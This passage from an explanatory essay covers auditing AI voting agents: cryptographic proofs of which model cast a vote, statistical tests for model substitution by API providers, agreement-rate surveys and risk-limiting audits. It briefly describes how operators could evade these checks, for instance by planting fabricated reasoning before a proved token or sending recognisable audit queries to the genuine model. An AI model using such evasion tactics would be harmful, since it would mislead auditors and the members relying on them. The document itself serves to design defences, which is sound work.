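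*Maverick* (2026) uses stored combinations of this kind to let a client check a public model while it runs on someone else's server. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores 3.3 GB and the server does no extra work. But the check convinces only the person who chose the secret numbers, since anyone else would have to trust that she hadn't shared them with the server.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince everyone that a model produced a vote without revealing the model's weights. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each vote, it commits to the intermediate values of the computation, usually in a Merkle tree, and hashes that commitment to derive the random numbers for the checks. It can't adjust the values to suit the checks, because any adjustment would change the random numbers. Anyone with the weight commitment, the input and the reply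 can then verify the proof. As Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, they also need an independent party to confirm that the weight commitment belongs to the declared model.

Proving has quickly become faster. A 2025 paper cited by noze reported 150 seconds per token for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a single processor core. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that a later system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens per second for the same model on one H100. The same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented a prover for smaller open models that can cover much longer texts. The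 table gives their reported results, and its last row is calculated for the organisation with 10,000 members.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
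| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Time to prove 10,000 votes on one graphics processor | 26 hours at 1,024 tokens each | 11 days at 4,096 tokens each |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve needs roughly 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary processing of the same text. A busy chat service could hardly sustain that, but a vote is short and can wait. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents, so proofs for all 10,000 members would cost about $640. The files would take up about 1.3 TiB. FlashProve's shorter limit of 1,024 tokens is a more serious obstacle, because many proposals would not fit within it along with a mandate.

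Both systems prove an integer version of the model, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable for an exact proof. On one set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's integer model at every position. An operator that wants to prove its vote later therefore has to declare the integer version and vote with it.

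The auditor must also check which tokens the proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks one token, which is enough if the agent's whole reply is "yes" or "no". But if the agent writes its reasons first, the default proof treats those reasons as part of the input. A dishonest operator could write an argument against the motion, insert it as the agent's own reasoning, and truthfully prove that the model then output "no". To prevent this, the agent should give its vote before its reasons, or the proof should cover the whole reply, as Sable's does.

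*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the integer version by proving random samples of an ordinary run. The preprint's default settings would let a provider replace just under half the tokens in a reply and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer checking whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model throughout, but it is a poor fit for ballots, because changing one token can reverse the vote.

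None of these systems is ready to certify an important vote alone. FlashProve's developers used formal verification software to prove its protocol sound, but that guarantee doesn't cover the fast program most people would use to check proofs. FlashProve is also an unmaintained research artifact, according to its code repository. Solberg recommends Sable in its current form for auditors and open models, because repeated proofs would gradually leak the weights of closed models.

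### Testing what a service serves

Some operators buy access to a closed model and cannot give an auditor a copy of it or a proof that it produced the votes. The auditor can still send the service a few hundred questions and test whether the answers look like the declared model's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formalized this as a statistical test. It compared samples from 31 commercial services with samples from Meta's published Llama weights and found that 11 of the services gave different distributions of answers. Compression or altered settings could cause such a difference, as could a different model.

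*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the service's answers against those of a trusted copy of the declared model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The paper also warns that a dishonest provider might recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so an auditor's questions should look like ordinary votes.

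A provider might also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for this by scoring how surprising each reply is to the claimed model. If *S* is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability at temperature *T*, the score is

*z* = (*S* − mean of *S* at *T*) / (standard deviation of *S* at *T*)

Harmless changes, such as a different temperature, shift the scores of all the replies together, while a substitute model produces some replies that are unusual at every temperature. The paper reports that rival tests accepting the same harmless changes had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

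Resellers are easier to test when the model's developer also offers an official service. *KBF* (2026) compares the reseller's service with the official one by probing the limits of what their models know. It caught all 155 substitutions in its trials. It also raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 17%.

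These tests take few resources and require trust only in the reference, but they assess the service as a whole and don't verify individual ballots. If an operator swapped the model for one vote in 10,000, a random check of 200 votes would have a 2% chance of including it. A compact fingerprint can tie the evidence to the ballot. With TOPLOC, a 2025 method, the operator saves a short summary of the model's internal values as the model generates text, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. An auditor, who must have the model's weights, later processes the finished text and checks whether the values are close enough to the saved ones. This can be up to 100 times faster than the original run, because the auditor doesn't have to generate the text one token at a time.

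### Choosing by stakes and budget

A club or small DAO should use an open model with repeatable software and a seed that the operator does not control. After the log closes, the auditor can re-run a random sample of 200 votes, which takes little more computation than casting them did. An integer model like Sable's makes this easier because its output depends only on its inputs. The auditor can then require an exact match and skip the proof, which takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

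If the organisation insists on a closed model, the contract should specify the exact version and give the auditor access to it for as long as members can dispute the result. Statistical tests can reveal a careless or greedy provider, but they should not be used to settle a dispute over one ballot. For votes on large sums, the most practical protection available now is hardware attestation in a third party's data centre, combined with re-running a sample.

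Proofs are worth their cost when the public must be able to check a vote without trusting the auditor, the operator or the chip maker. An organisation could start with a sample of votes here too. At Sable's reported speed and price, proving 200 votes would take about five hours and cost about $13.

A vote can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If the model misreads a motion, the re-runs will repeat the mistake, the hardware will attest to the program that made it, and the proof will be valid. The vote will also pass if the model favours higher fees whatever its principals say, or if the mandate itself is wrong.

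## Measuring how often the agent votes as its principal would

To learn whether agents vote as their principals would have, an auditor has to ask some of the principals. The *agreement rate* is the share of votes on which a voting agent and its principal, asked separately, choose the same option. The procedure for estimating this rate comes from opinion polling, and researchers already use versions of the procedure to test AI models of individual people. No one seems to have published an agreement rate for an agent that casts real ballots.

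### Asking before showing

In the organisation with the disputed fee, the auditor draws 400 of the 10,000 members at random after the operator has published its signed log. Before each member learns how her agent voted and, if possible, before the organisation announces the result, the auditor asks her how she would vote.

The standard in a member's mandate determines what she reads before answering. If the agent should vote as she would today, she gets only the motion and the notice that members normally receive. If it should vote as she would after studying the question, she also gets background material that both sides of the debate accept as fair. Half the members see "yes" listed first and half see "no". They can also answer that they would abstain or that they have no view. The auditor counts the "no view" answers separately, because a member who guesses at random between yes and no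 will match her agent half the time whatever the agent does. The auditor opens the logged votes and compares them with the members' answers only after these steps.

Showing each member her agent's vote and asking whether she approves inflates agreement, though it takes less work than asking for her independent answer. Some members have no strong view, others assume the agent knew something they didn't, and objecting takes more effort than approving. Suppose 85% of agents match their members' independent answers, and all those members approve. If half of the remaining 15% also approve, the approval rate is 92.5%.

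In a Swedish experiment, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed some of the answers that people had just given to a questionnaire on moral issues. 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. People also misjudge how well an agent represents them. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, some participants preferred the agent with written instructions to the one with their past choices. On average, they believed that the agent with instructions would match them better, but it matched them worse. Approval may be worth recording as a measure of satisfaction, but an auditor should not report it as agreement.

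### The rate and its margin of error

If 340 of the 400 members give the same answer as their agents, the estimated agreement rate *p* is 340/400, or 85%. With *n* members in the sample, the 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/400) = 0.85 ± 0.035

The interval runs from 81.5% to 88.5%. It implies that roughly 1,500 of the 10,000 agents voted differently from their members, although some of those errors will cancel out in the total.

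The margin of error covers only the chance variation from random sampling. If the auditor had to approach 500 members to get 400 answers, the rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 68% to 88%, depending on the 100 who did not reply. People who ignore surveys may also neglect their mandates, so the auditor should follow up with them and publish the response rate.

Asking fewer members about more motions saves money, but each extra answer adds less information, because an agent that misunderstands a member tends to do so repeatedly. With *m* answers per member, dividing the total number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between the agent matching a member on one motion and matching the same member on another. If 40 members each answer ten questions and ρ is 0.2, their 400 answers are equivalent to about 143 independent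 ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.5 to 5.9 percentage points.

### Allowing for people who contradict themselves

Even a perfect agent would not match every answer, because people don't always repeat their own. Suppose the auditor asks the 400 members again two weeks later, and 90% give the same answer as before. The *normalised* agreement rate divides the agent's agreement by the members' own consistency:

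0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94

Dividing the agent's agreement rate by the members' own consistency rate is fair if the members' inconsistency is mostly noise, such as slips and near-indifference. It helps an auditor compare agents tested on questions that differ in how hard they are to answer consistently. Both rates have to come from the same questions and similar people, with a short gap between the two surveys. If there was a heated debate between the surveys, some members will have changed their minds, and dividing by their lower consistency would inflate the agent's score and hide errors it made before the debate.

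Even when the inconsistency is pure noise, 0.94 does not mean that the agent is right 94% of the time. Suppose each member has a settled view but gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, independently on each occasion. Her two answers agree with probability

(1 − *e*)² + *e*²

which is 0.90 when *e* is about 0.053. An agent that always voted for her settled view would match 94.7% of her answers and get a normalised rate of 1.05, so a score of 1 is not perfection. An agent that votes for her settled view with probability *a* matches her answer with probability

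*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Setting this to 0.85 gives an *a* of about 0.89, so the agent votes against the settled views of 11% of members, nearly twice the share calculated from the normalised rate.

The distortion is worse on questions that people find confusing. If members repeat their answers only 60% of the time, an agent that tosses a coin gets a normalised score of 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. An operator could improve its score by choosing such questions, so the auditor should publish the raw rate and the members' consistency beside the normalised score.

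### Comparing the agent with something simpler

An agreement rate also means little until the auditor knows what a cruder method would have scored. Suppose the same 400 members answered a question about longer opening hours for the clubhouse, and 320 were in favour. An agent that ignored its mandates and always voted with the majority would match 80% of them. An agent that matched 85% would have closed only a quarter of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement:

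(0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

If 54% of members wanted a yes vote on the fee, an agent that always voted yes would match 54% of them. An agent that matched 85% would close about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement.

Other baselines can show what the agent gained from the mandate. One is the model's default lean, which Fulay, Zhu and colleagues measured by asking models whether each policy would benefit society as a whole. Giving the model only the member's age, education and similar facts shows how often a stereotype would match the member's answer. The auditor can also shuffle the records and compare each agent's vote with a different member's answer. If agents and members both split 54 to 46 on the fee, shuffled pairs will match about half the time. If shuffling barely lowers the agreement rate, the agents' votes have little to do with the individuals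 they represent.

### What tests on real people have found

In 2024, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo carried out an early test of how well language models predict people's political choices. The study is now the first chapter of a thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). Augmented democracy is the idea that personal software agents could let citizens decide on individual policies instead of choosing between whole party programmes. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation.

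The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, and the next best 70.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models also beat a more demanding baseline in 21 of 24 comparisons. This "bundle rule" assumes that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule could make no prediction, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time, so their predictions evidently relied on more than party loyalty. For some models, however, reversing the order of the two policies could change the prediction more than 30% of the time, which would make them unreliable in a way that matters for a ballot. The study measured the stability of the group's overall ranking, not how often individuals repeated their choices, so the accuracy rates cannot be adjusted for people's own inconsistency.

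Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave their models far more information about each person. An AI interviewer spoke to each of more than 1,000 Americans for two hours, and the participants repeated a set of surveys and experiments two weeks later. The resulting agents became known for reproducing people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, with 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that this figure is normalised and reports about 70% for agents given only demographic facts. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a smaller gain, from 74% with demographics to 83% with the interview. Both papers indicate that the interviews improved accuracy, but that agents could achieve much of that accuracy with demographic facts alone.

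Later work tested digital twins on less familiar questions. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. Its creators reported that twins built from these answers were 72% accurate, or 88% after normalisation. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 took part. They counted near misses as partly correct, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when its human answered 5 scored 83%. On this measure, the twins scored 74.8%, the same model with no personal information scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

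The twins' answers also poorly reflected how people differed from one another. On a given question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins' answers differed in the same proportions as the people's. Correlations were even lower on political questions. Switching to newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not help.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can have a high normalised rate and still miss the individual. They predicted each person's answer to a question by averaging everyone else's answers. This baseline beat the AI models in all four datasets they examined. In Twin-2K-500 it reached 92.6% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, while the twins reached 89.0%. An operator could therefore truthfully advertise a normalised rate of 0.89 for a twin that predicts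 a person's answers less accurately than a method that ignores that person. The baseline has an advantage because it uses other people's answers, which an agent normally can't see before it votes. An auditor who has surveyed 400 members has those answers and can make the comparison.

People's inconsistency explains only part of the twins' failure. Ahn and colleagues separated the lasting part of people's views on particular questions from random variation. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that lasting part, while the twins recovered about 10%. The twins did better on the ten questions about support for policies, which are the closest to voting, recovering about a quarter.

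In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built models of 500 people from a long-running household survey in the Netherlands. They used a stricter measure, counting only exact matches with the answers those people gave later. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 and for the versions of the twins that the other two papers use as their main test.

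| Test | What counts as accurate | No personal data | Demographics only | Full personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, new questions | Closeness to the person's answer | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Ahn and colleagues, Twin-2K-500 | Closeness to the person's answer | 75.6% (average of others' answers) | – | 72.7% |
| Jia and colleagues, Dutch survey | Exact match | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |

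These tests cover surveys rather than ballots, and a vote should be easier to predict than an answer on a seven-point scale. Jia and colleagues found that questions with two options were among the easiest to predict. They got their best results when they gave the model a person's earlier answers to related questions, so a few past votes on fees may help a voting agent more than a long personality test.

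A model trained on human answers can seem more accurate than it is if it is tested on the same material. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. It accounted for 7.6% of the variation between people on those experiments, but only 0.7% on 40 new ones. An auditor should therefore test an agent on motions that its operator has not used to train or adjust it.

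### Matching the result is not matching a principal

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, with its agent's choice matching the final result 92.5% of the time. The agent considered 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, along with forum discussions, market data and the votes as they came in. Regular human voters were on the winning side 76.6% of the time on average, and the paper concludes that the agent could substitute for an average voter.

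But this agent had no principal, only instructions to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth. The study compared its choices with what each DAO decided, not with what any token holder wanted. A human voter on the losing side has not made an error, because she may have wanted a different outcome. In the fee vote, an agent that voted yes for all 10,000 members would match the result but cast the wrong ballot for every member who wanted a no.

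The 92.5% match rate is also high largely because many votes were easy to predict. On average, the winning option had 94% of the voting power. On 156 contested proposals, where the winning option had no more than 60%, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time. On the 118 of these with a simple for-or-against choice, it matched 58.1%, with a margin of error of almost nine points, so it may have done no better than a coin toss. Hiding the votes in progress and the current discussion made little difference, as the agent still matched 91.7% of all the results.

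Human delegates in DAOs raise the same measurement problem. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) compared token holders' interests with their chosen delegates' behaviour. They gathered forum discussions from 14 DAOs and voting records from five, and linked 391 blockchain addresses to forum accounts. They used a language model to identify the topics and opinions in 15,259 posts, and sorted the posts' writers into five groups, such as those mainly concerned with finance or new projects. They conclude that delegations often don't match what token holders say they care about.

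That is plausible, because the main website for choosing delegates ranks them by voting power rather than by their views. But people who share an interest may still vote differently, as when two people who both care about the treasury want to do opposite things with it. The 391 addresses are also fewer than 1% of the delegates listed on the site, and people who write on forums are probably more engaged than the typical holder who delegates her vote. The study's main results cover interests and the concentration of power. Measuring an agreement rate would require asking holders how they would have voted.

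Droll, Kaushik and Messias, in *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, propose software that would monitor delegates and alert holders when a vote conflicts with their values. They plan to test a prototype with users. The software could help an auditor decide which delegates to examine first, but it would infer holders' values from data instead of asking them how they would vote.

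### Who the average leaves out

In a vote on the clubhouse's opening hours, an agent that matches 340 of 400 members could match 312 of the 320 who are in favour but only 28 of the 80 who are against. Its overall agreement rate would be 85%, but the rate would be 97.5% for supporters and 35% for opponents, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The auditor should therefore always report agreement separately for members who wanted a yes and members who wanted a no.

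Accuracy also varied between groups. Gudiño-Rosero reports that all six models predicted the choices of left-wing Brazilians better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of college-educated people better than those of people without a degree. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for Americans with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Jia and colleagues found little difference by gender, age or type of household, but their models were much less accurate for people with rare patterns of answers and on questions that divided people. An agent could therefore pass a check on gender and age and still vote wrongly for most members who hold unusual opinions.

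Models may fail people who are far from typical because they predict something close to an ordinary answer for everyone. For this reason, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) separately tested people with unusually high or low personality scores, and found that many models stayed close to typical scores. A similar failure could affect supporters of small parties. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Google's Gemini the policy preferences of 6,022 people from a German election survey and asked it to recommend a party to each. For just under 70% of them, Gemini chose the same party as a formula that picks the one closest to the person's views. But it hardly ever recommended Die Linke or BSW, so its advice would have been poor for most people whose views were closest to those parties.

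A sample large enough for the overall rate is often too small for these comparisons. If 40 of the 400 members joined this year and the agents vote as half of them would, the margin of error for new members is more than 15 points. The table shows roughly how many answers each kind of breakdown needs.

| Breakdown | Example | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One group | New members, 10% of the total | 100 from the group, for a margin of 10 points or less. A plain random sample would have to include about 1,000 members, so it is cheaper to draw new members separately |
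| Two groups | Members with and without a degree | 250 from each, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75% |
| One topic | Votes on spending | 200 from different members, for a margin of 5 points at 85% agreement |
| Unusual opinion | The 10% who oppose a popular motion | 100 opponents, for a margin of 10 points or less. This takes about 1,000 answers unless earlier votes show who the opponents are likely to be |

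When the auditor samples extra people from a small group, their answers must be weighted in the overall rate by the group's share of the organisation. If new members are 10% of the organisation, their answers should have 10% of the weight, even if they gave a third of the answers.

The auditor should also choose the groups and the lowest acceptable rate for each before seeing the results. With 20 groups, about one of the 95% confidence intervals will miss the true rate by chance, and an auditor who searches long enough will find a group that seems badly served. If a group falls below its minimum, the auditor can draw a fresh sample from that group and measure the rate again.

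## Testing whether wrong votes changed the result

Two sets of voting agents can match their principals equally often even though only one set produces the right result. In the fee vote, 5,400 agents voted yes and 4,600 voted no. The table shows two ways that about 15% of those votes could have been wrong.

| Yes votes that should have been no | No votes that should have been yes | Agreement rate | Members who wanted a yes | Correct result |
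|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (810) | 15% (690) | 85.0% | 5,280 (52.8%) | Motion passes |
| 20% (1,080) | 10% (460) | 84.6% | 4,780 (47.8%) | Motion fails |

A survey of 400 members could not distinguish an agreement rate of 85% from one of 84.6%. The result depends on how far the errors cancel out. The motion deserved to pass if the wrong yes votes outnumbered the wrong no votes by fewer than 400. Election researchers also distinguish the error rate from the result. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026), for example, defines an election's "noise level" as the share of ballots that differ from their electronic records, and tests separately whether the reported winners really won.

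### How a risk-limiting audit works

A *risk-limiting audit* checks a random sample of paper ballots and keeps adding to it until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence never gets that strong, officials count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported result is wrong. With a 5% limit, the audit will catch a wrong result at least 95% of the time, whatever caused the error. Lindeman and Stark warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012) that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. Stark reports in *ALPHA* (2022) that fifteen US states had authorised or required such audits by 2022.

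In a *comparison audit*, officials draw ballots at random, read each one and compare it with the machine's record of the same ballot. They look mainly for *overstatements*, errors that made the winner's lead look too big. Recording a blank ballot as a vote for the winner overstates the lead by one vote, and recording a loser's vote as the winner's overstates it by two. The *diluted margin*, *m*, is the reported lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. In the fee vote it is 800/10,000, or 8%. At a 5% risk limit, officials can stop after *n* ballots if

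*n* ≥ (6.2 + 1.4*o*₁ + 7*o*₂) / *m*

where *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the numbers of one-vote and two-vote overstatements in the sample. Lindeman and Stark give the rule for a 10% limit, at which 4.8 replaces 6.2. They also subtract something for errors that made the lead look too small. Their printed deduction for two-vote errors is 88% of the penalty for a two-vote overstatement, which looks like a misprint, since the formula behind the rule gives about 20%. An auditor can safely leave the deductions out.

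If the sample contains no errors, the fee audit can stop after 78 ballots (6.2/0.08). That is enough because a wrong result would require at least 400 two-vote overstatements, or 4% of all records, and the chance that 78 random draws would miss all of them is 0.96^78, or about 4%. Each two-vote overstatement that officials find adds about 88 ballots to the sample.

Merced County, California, used a version of this rule in 2011. In the city of Merced's mayoral race, the leader was 192 votes ahead on 7,120 ballots, a diluted margin of 2.7%. Four people each contributed two digits to a number that determined the random draw, so nobody could choose the ballots. All 198 ballots in the sample matched their records, and the audit confirmed the winner at a 10% risk limit.

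A *ballot-polling audit* works without records of individual ballots. Officials draw ballots and update a running score, *T*, which starts at 1. If the reported winner has a share *s* of the vote, each ballot for the winner multiplies *T* by 2*s*, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − *s*). At a 5% risk limit, the audit confirms the result when *T* reaches 20. If the voters were evenly split, each draw would leave *T* unchanged on average, so *T* would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner had lost, that chance would be even smaller. *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, introduced this test to elections.

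Polling requires far more ballots when the race is close. Lindeman and Stark expect an audit at a 10% risk limit to examine 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. The choice of method affects the number of ballots just as much. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculates that his newer method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300. ONEAudit can work from totals for groups of ballots, so it might suit a voting service that cannot release individual votes.

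### From paper ballots to members' wishes

These methods come from paper elections, and nobody seems to have published an audit that uses them to test whether a result reflects principals' wishes.

An election audit depends on a record that voters made or checked themselves. In *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, Stark (2020) stresses that the audit method checks only the tabulation. Some polling stations use machines that print a completed ballot for the voter to check, but experiments found that few voters check it carefully, even when told to. Stark therefore doesn't accept these printouts as evidence of what voters wanted. A voting agent's ballot is even weaker evidence, because the principal may never see it.

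An auditor can still run a comparison audit of the counted ballots against the agents' logged decisions. Errors should be rare in this comparison, and 78 draws would probably be enough for the fee vote. This would confirm that the count reflects the agents' decisions. To check whether the result reflects what members wanted, the auditor has to interview members as in the agreement survey, treating each answer as the paper ballot and the agent's vote as the machine's reading of it.

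The simple comparison rule fails at this point. Lindeman and Stark expect two-vote overstatements to be very rare, because a working scanner should not give one candidate's vote to another. With 15% errors on each side, an auditor who interviewed 100 members would find about eight whose yes vote should have been a no, which would add about 700 interviews to the target. Even with the generous printed deduction for wrong no votes, the target would grow by nearly 180 for every 100 interviews, so the auditor would never reach it, although the motion had really passed. *RAIRE* (2019) simulated comparison audits with error rates from 1% to 5% and found that they usually still needed fewer ballots than polling, but voting agents may make errors several times as often.

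### Confirming a true majority of 52.8%

Stark's 2020 framework, SHANGRLA, checks a result by testing an average. The auditor scores each interview 1 if the member wanted a yes, 0 if she wanted a no, and ½ if she would have abstained or has no view. The motion deserved to pass if the average over all members is above ½. A motion that needs two-thirds of the votes fits the same test if each yes scores ¾ instead of 1. Many voting rules reduce to one or more averages of this kind, so auditors can check most of them the same way.

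The most direct test ignores the agents' votes and polls members with the *T* score. If true support is 52.8% and the auditor sets the test to that figure, each yes multiplies *T* by 1.056 and each no by 0.944. Suppose 1,004 of 1,900 members wanted a yes:

*T* = 1.056^1,004 × 0.944^896 ≈ 21.5

This is above 20, so the auditor can confirm the result. On average this takes about 1,900 interviews, roughly twice as many as it would if true support were the reported 54%.

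But the auditor doesn't know the true figure in advance. If she sets the test to the reported 54%, the average rises to about 2,350 interviews. If true support is between 50% and 52%, *T* tends to shrink and the audit will probably never confirm a correct result. ALPHA, Stark's later method, avoids this by estimating support from the interviews so far and adjusting the test before each new one. It also allows draws without replacement, so the auditor doesn't have to count the same member twice.

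Auditors usually conduct interviews in rounds. In *PROVIDENCE*, Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski (2023) developed a polling method that lets the auditor look at the results of one round before choosing the size of the next, without weakening the risk limit. They also warn against very small rounds, which make a misleading sample more likely. An auditor of the fee vote might start with 1,000 interviews and then decide how many more to commission.

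Opening the agents' votes for the members in the sample reduces the work. The auditor already knows that exactly 54% of all agents voted yes, so only the difference between members' wishes and their agents' votes is uncertain. For each member, let *d* be 1 if she wanted a yes and her agent voted no, −1 if she wanted a no and her agent voted yes, and 0 if they agree. Then

true support = 0.54 + average of *d*

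In the first case in the table, *d* is −1 for 8.1% of members, 1 for 6.9% and 0 for the other 85%. Its average is −0.012, which gives 52.8%. Because *d* is usually zero, it varies less from member to member than the wishes themselves do:

variance of *d* = 0.081 + 0.069 − 0.012² ≈ 0.150

variance of wishes = 0.528 × 0.472 ≈ 0.249

The number of interviews an auditor needs is proportional to the variance, so measuring the difference takes about 0.6 times as many (0.150/0.249), or about 1,150 instead of 1,900.

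The saving depends on how accurate the agents are. If 2% of their votes were wrong, estimating the difference between votes and wishes would take about a twelfth of the interviews that polling alone needs. If more than about a quarter were wrong, the difference would vary more than the wishes do, and the auditor would do better to ignore the agents' votes. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) solves a similar problem in company accounts. Its method gives a prediction more weight the better it has matched the auditor's own checks, and gives little or no weight to a useless one. In the fee vote, the best weighting would cut the sample to about half of what polling alone needs.

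### Members who do not answer

Officials can nearly always find a paper ballot, but members can ignore a survey. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, deal with ballots that are on the official list but missing from the box. When the random sample includes such a ballot, the auditor assumes it showed the vote that would cast most doubt on the result. The auditor needs to make this assumption only for missing ballots in the sample. They prove that this method keeps the real risk within the stated limit, provided the auditor has an upper bound on the total number of ballots. *MERGE* (2024), a design for people who vote in person at distant polling places, applies the same rule to paper ballots that are delayed or lost in the post.

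For the fee vote, the auditor would count each silent member as someone who wanted a no. If 52.8% of those who answer wanted a yes and a share *r* of the sample doesn't reply, worst-case support is

0.528 × (1 − *r*)

Worst-case support falls below one half once *r* exceeds 5.3%, and few surveys have so few people who don't reply. Even if only 3% didn't reply, worst-case support would be 51.2%, and polling would take about 10,000 draws on average, as many as there are members. If one person in five didn't reply, as in the earlier example of 400 replies from 500 members, at least 62.5% of those who did would have to want a yes for worst-case support to reach one half.

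The worst case is usually too pessimistic, because it assumes that every silent member opposes the motion. The auditor can also report how low support among the silent members would have to be to change the result. With a fifth of the sample silent and 52.8% support among the rest, the motion would have failed only if fewer than 38.8% of the silent members wanted it. Readers can judge whether that is likely, but the 5% limit doesn't cover their judgment. Money is better spent on pursuing silent members than on enlarging the sample, because an auditor who gets replies from 96% of 1,000 members will usually learn more than one who gets replies from 50% of 4,000.

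### Opinions that change after the vote

Unlike a marked ballot, a member's opinion may change before the audit, especially once she has received a bill for the higher fee. Suppose that by the time of the interviews, 7% of the motion's supporters have turned against it and 1% of its opponents have started supporting it. True support at the time of the vote was 52.8%, but the audit would measure 49.6% and cast doubt on a correct result. A shift the other way is more dangerous, because it could confirm a wrong result. Members may rally behind a decision once it has passed, or say they wanted it because it won. A larger sample would not correct this error, since it would only measure the new opinions more precisely.

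The auditor should therefore finish the first round of interviews within days, if possible before the organisation announces the result. The auditor can also interview a random part of the sample during the last days of voting and compare the two groups' answers. These early interviews could prompt members to change their mandates, so the auditor should keep that group small and record any changes.

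Random errors do less harm. If each member gives the wrong answer 5.3% of the time, whichever way she leans, measured support moves towards one half, from 52.8% to 52.5%. This raises the average sample size by about a quarter, but errors that are equally common on both sides cannot make a losing motion appear to have passed.

### Votes weighted by shares or tokens

In a company or a DAO, a single wrong vote can change the result. Suppose token holders pass a motion by 540,000 votes to 460,000. If a holder with 100,000 tokens wanted to vote no but her agent voted yes, the motion should have failed by 560,000 to 440,000. A random sample of 78 from 10,000 holders would have less than a 1% chance of including her.

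The auditor can fix this by drawing tokens instead of people. If the auditor picks 78 tokens at random and interviews their owners, the chance of missing this holder is 0.9^78, or about 0.03%. The comparison rule then works as before, with tokens in place of ballots and the same 8% margin. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that financial auditors commonly sample accounts this way, in proportion to their reported dollar value.

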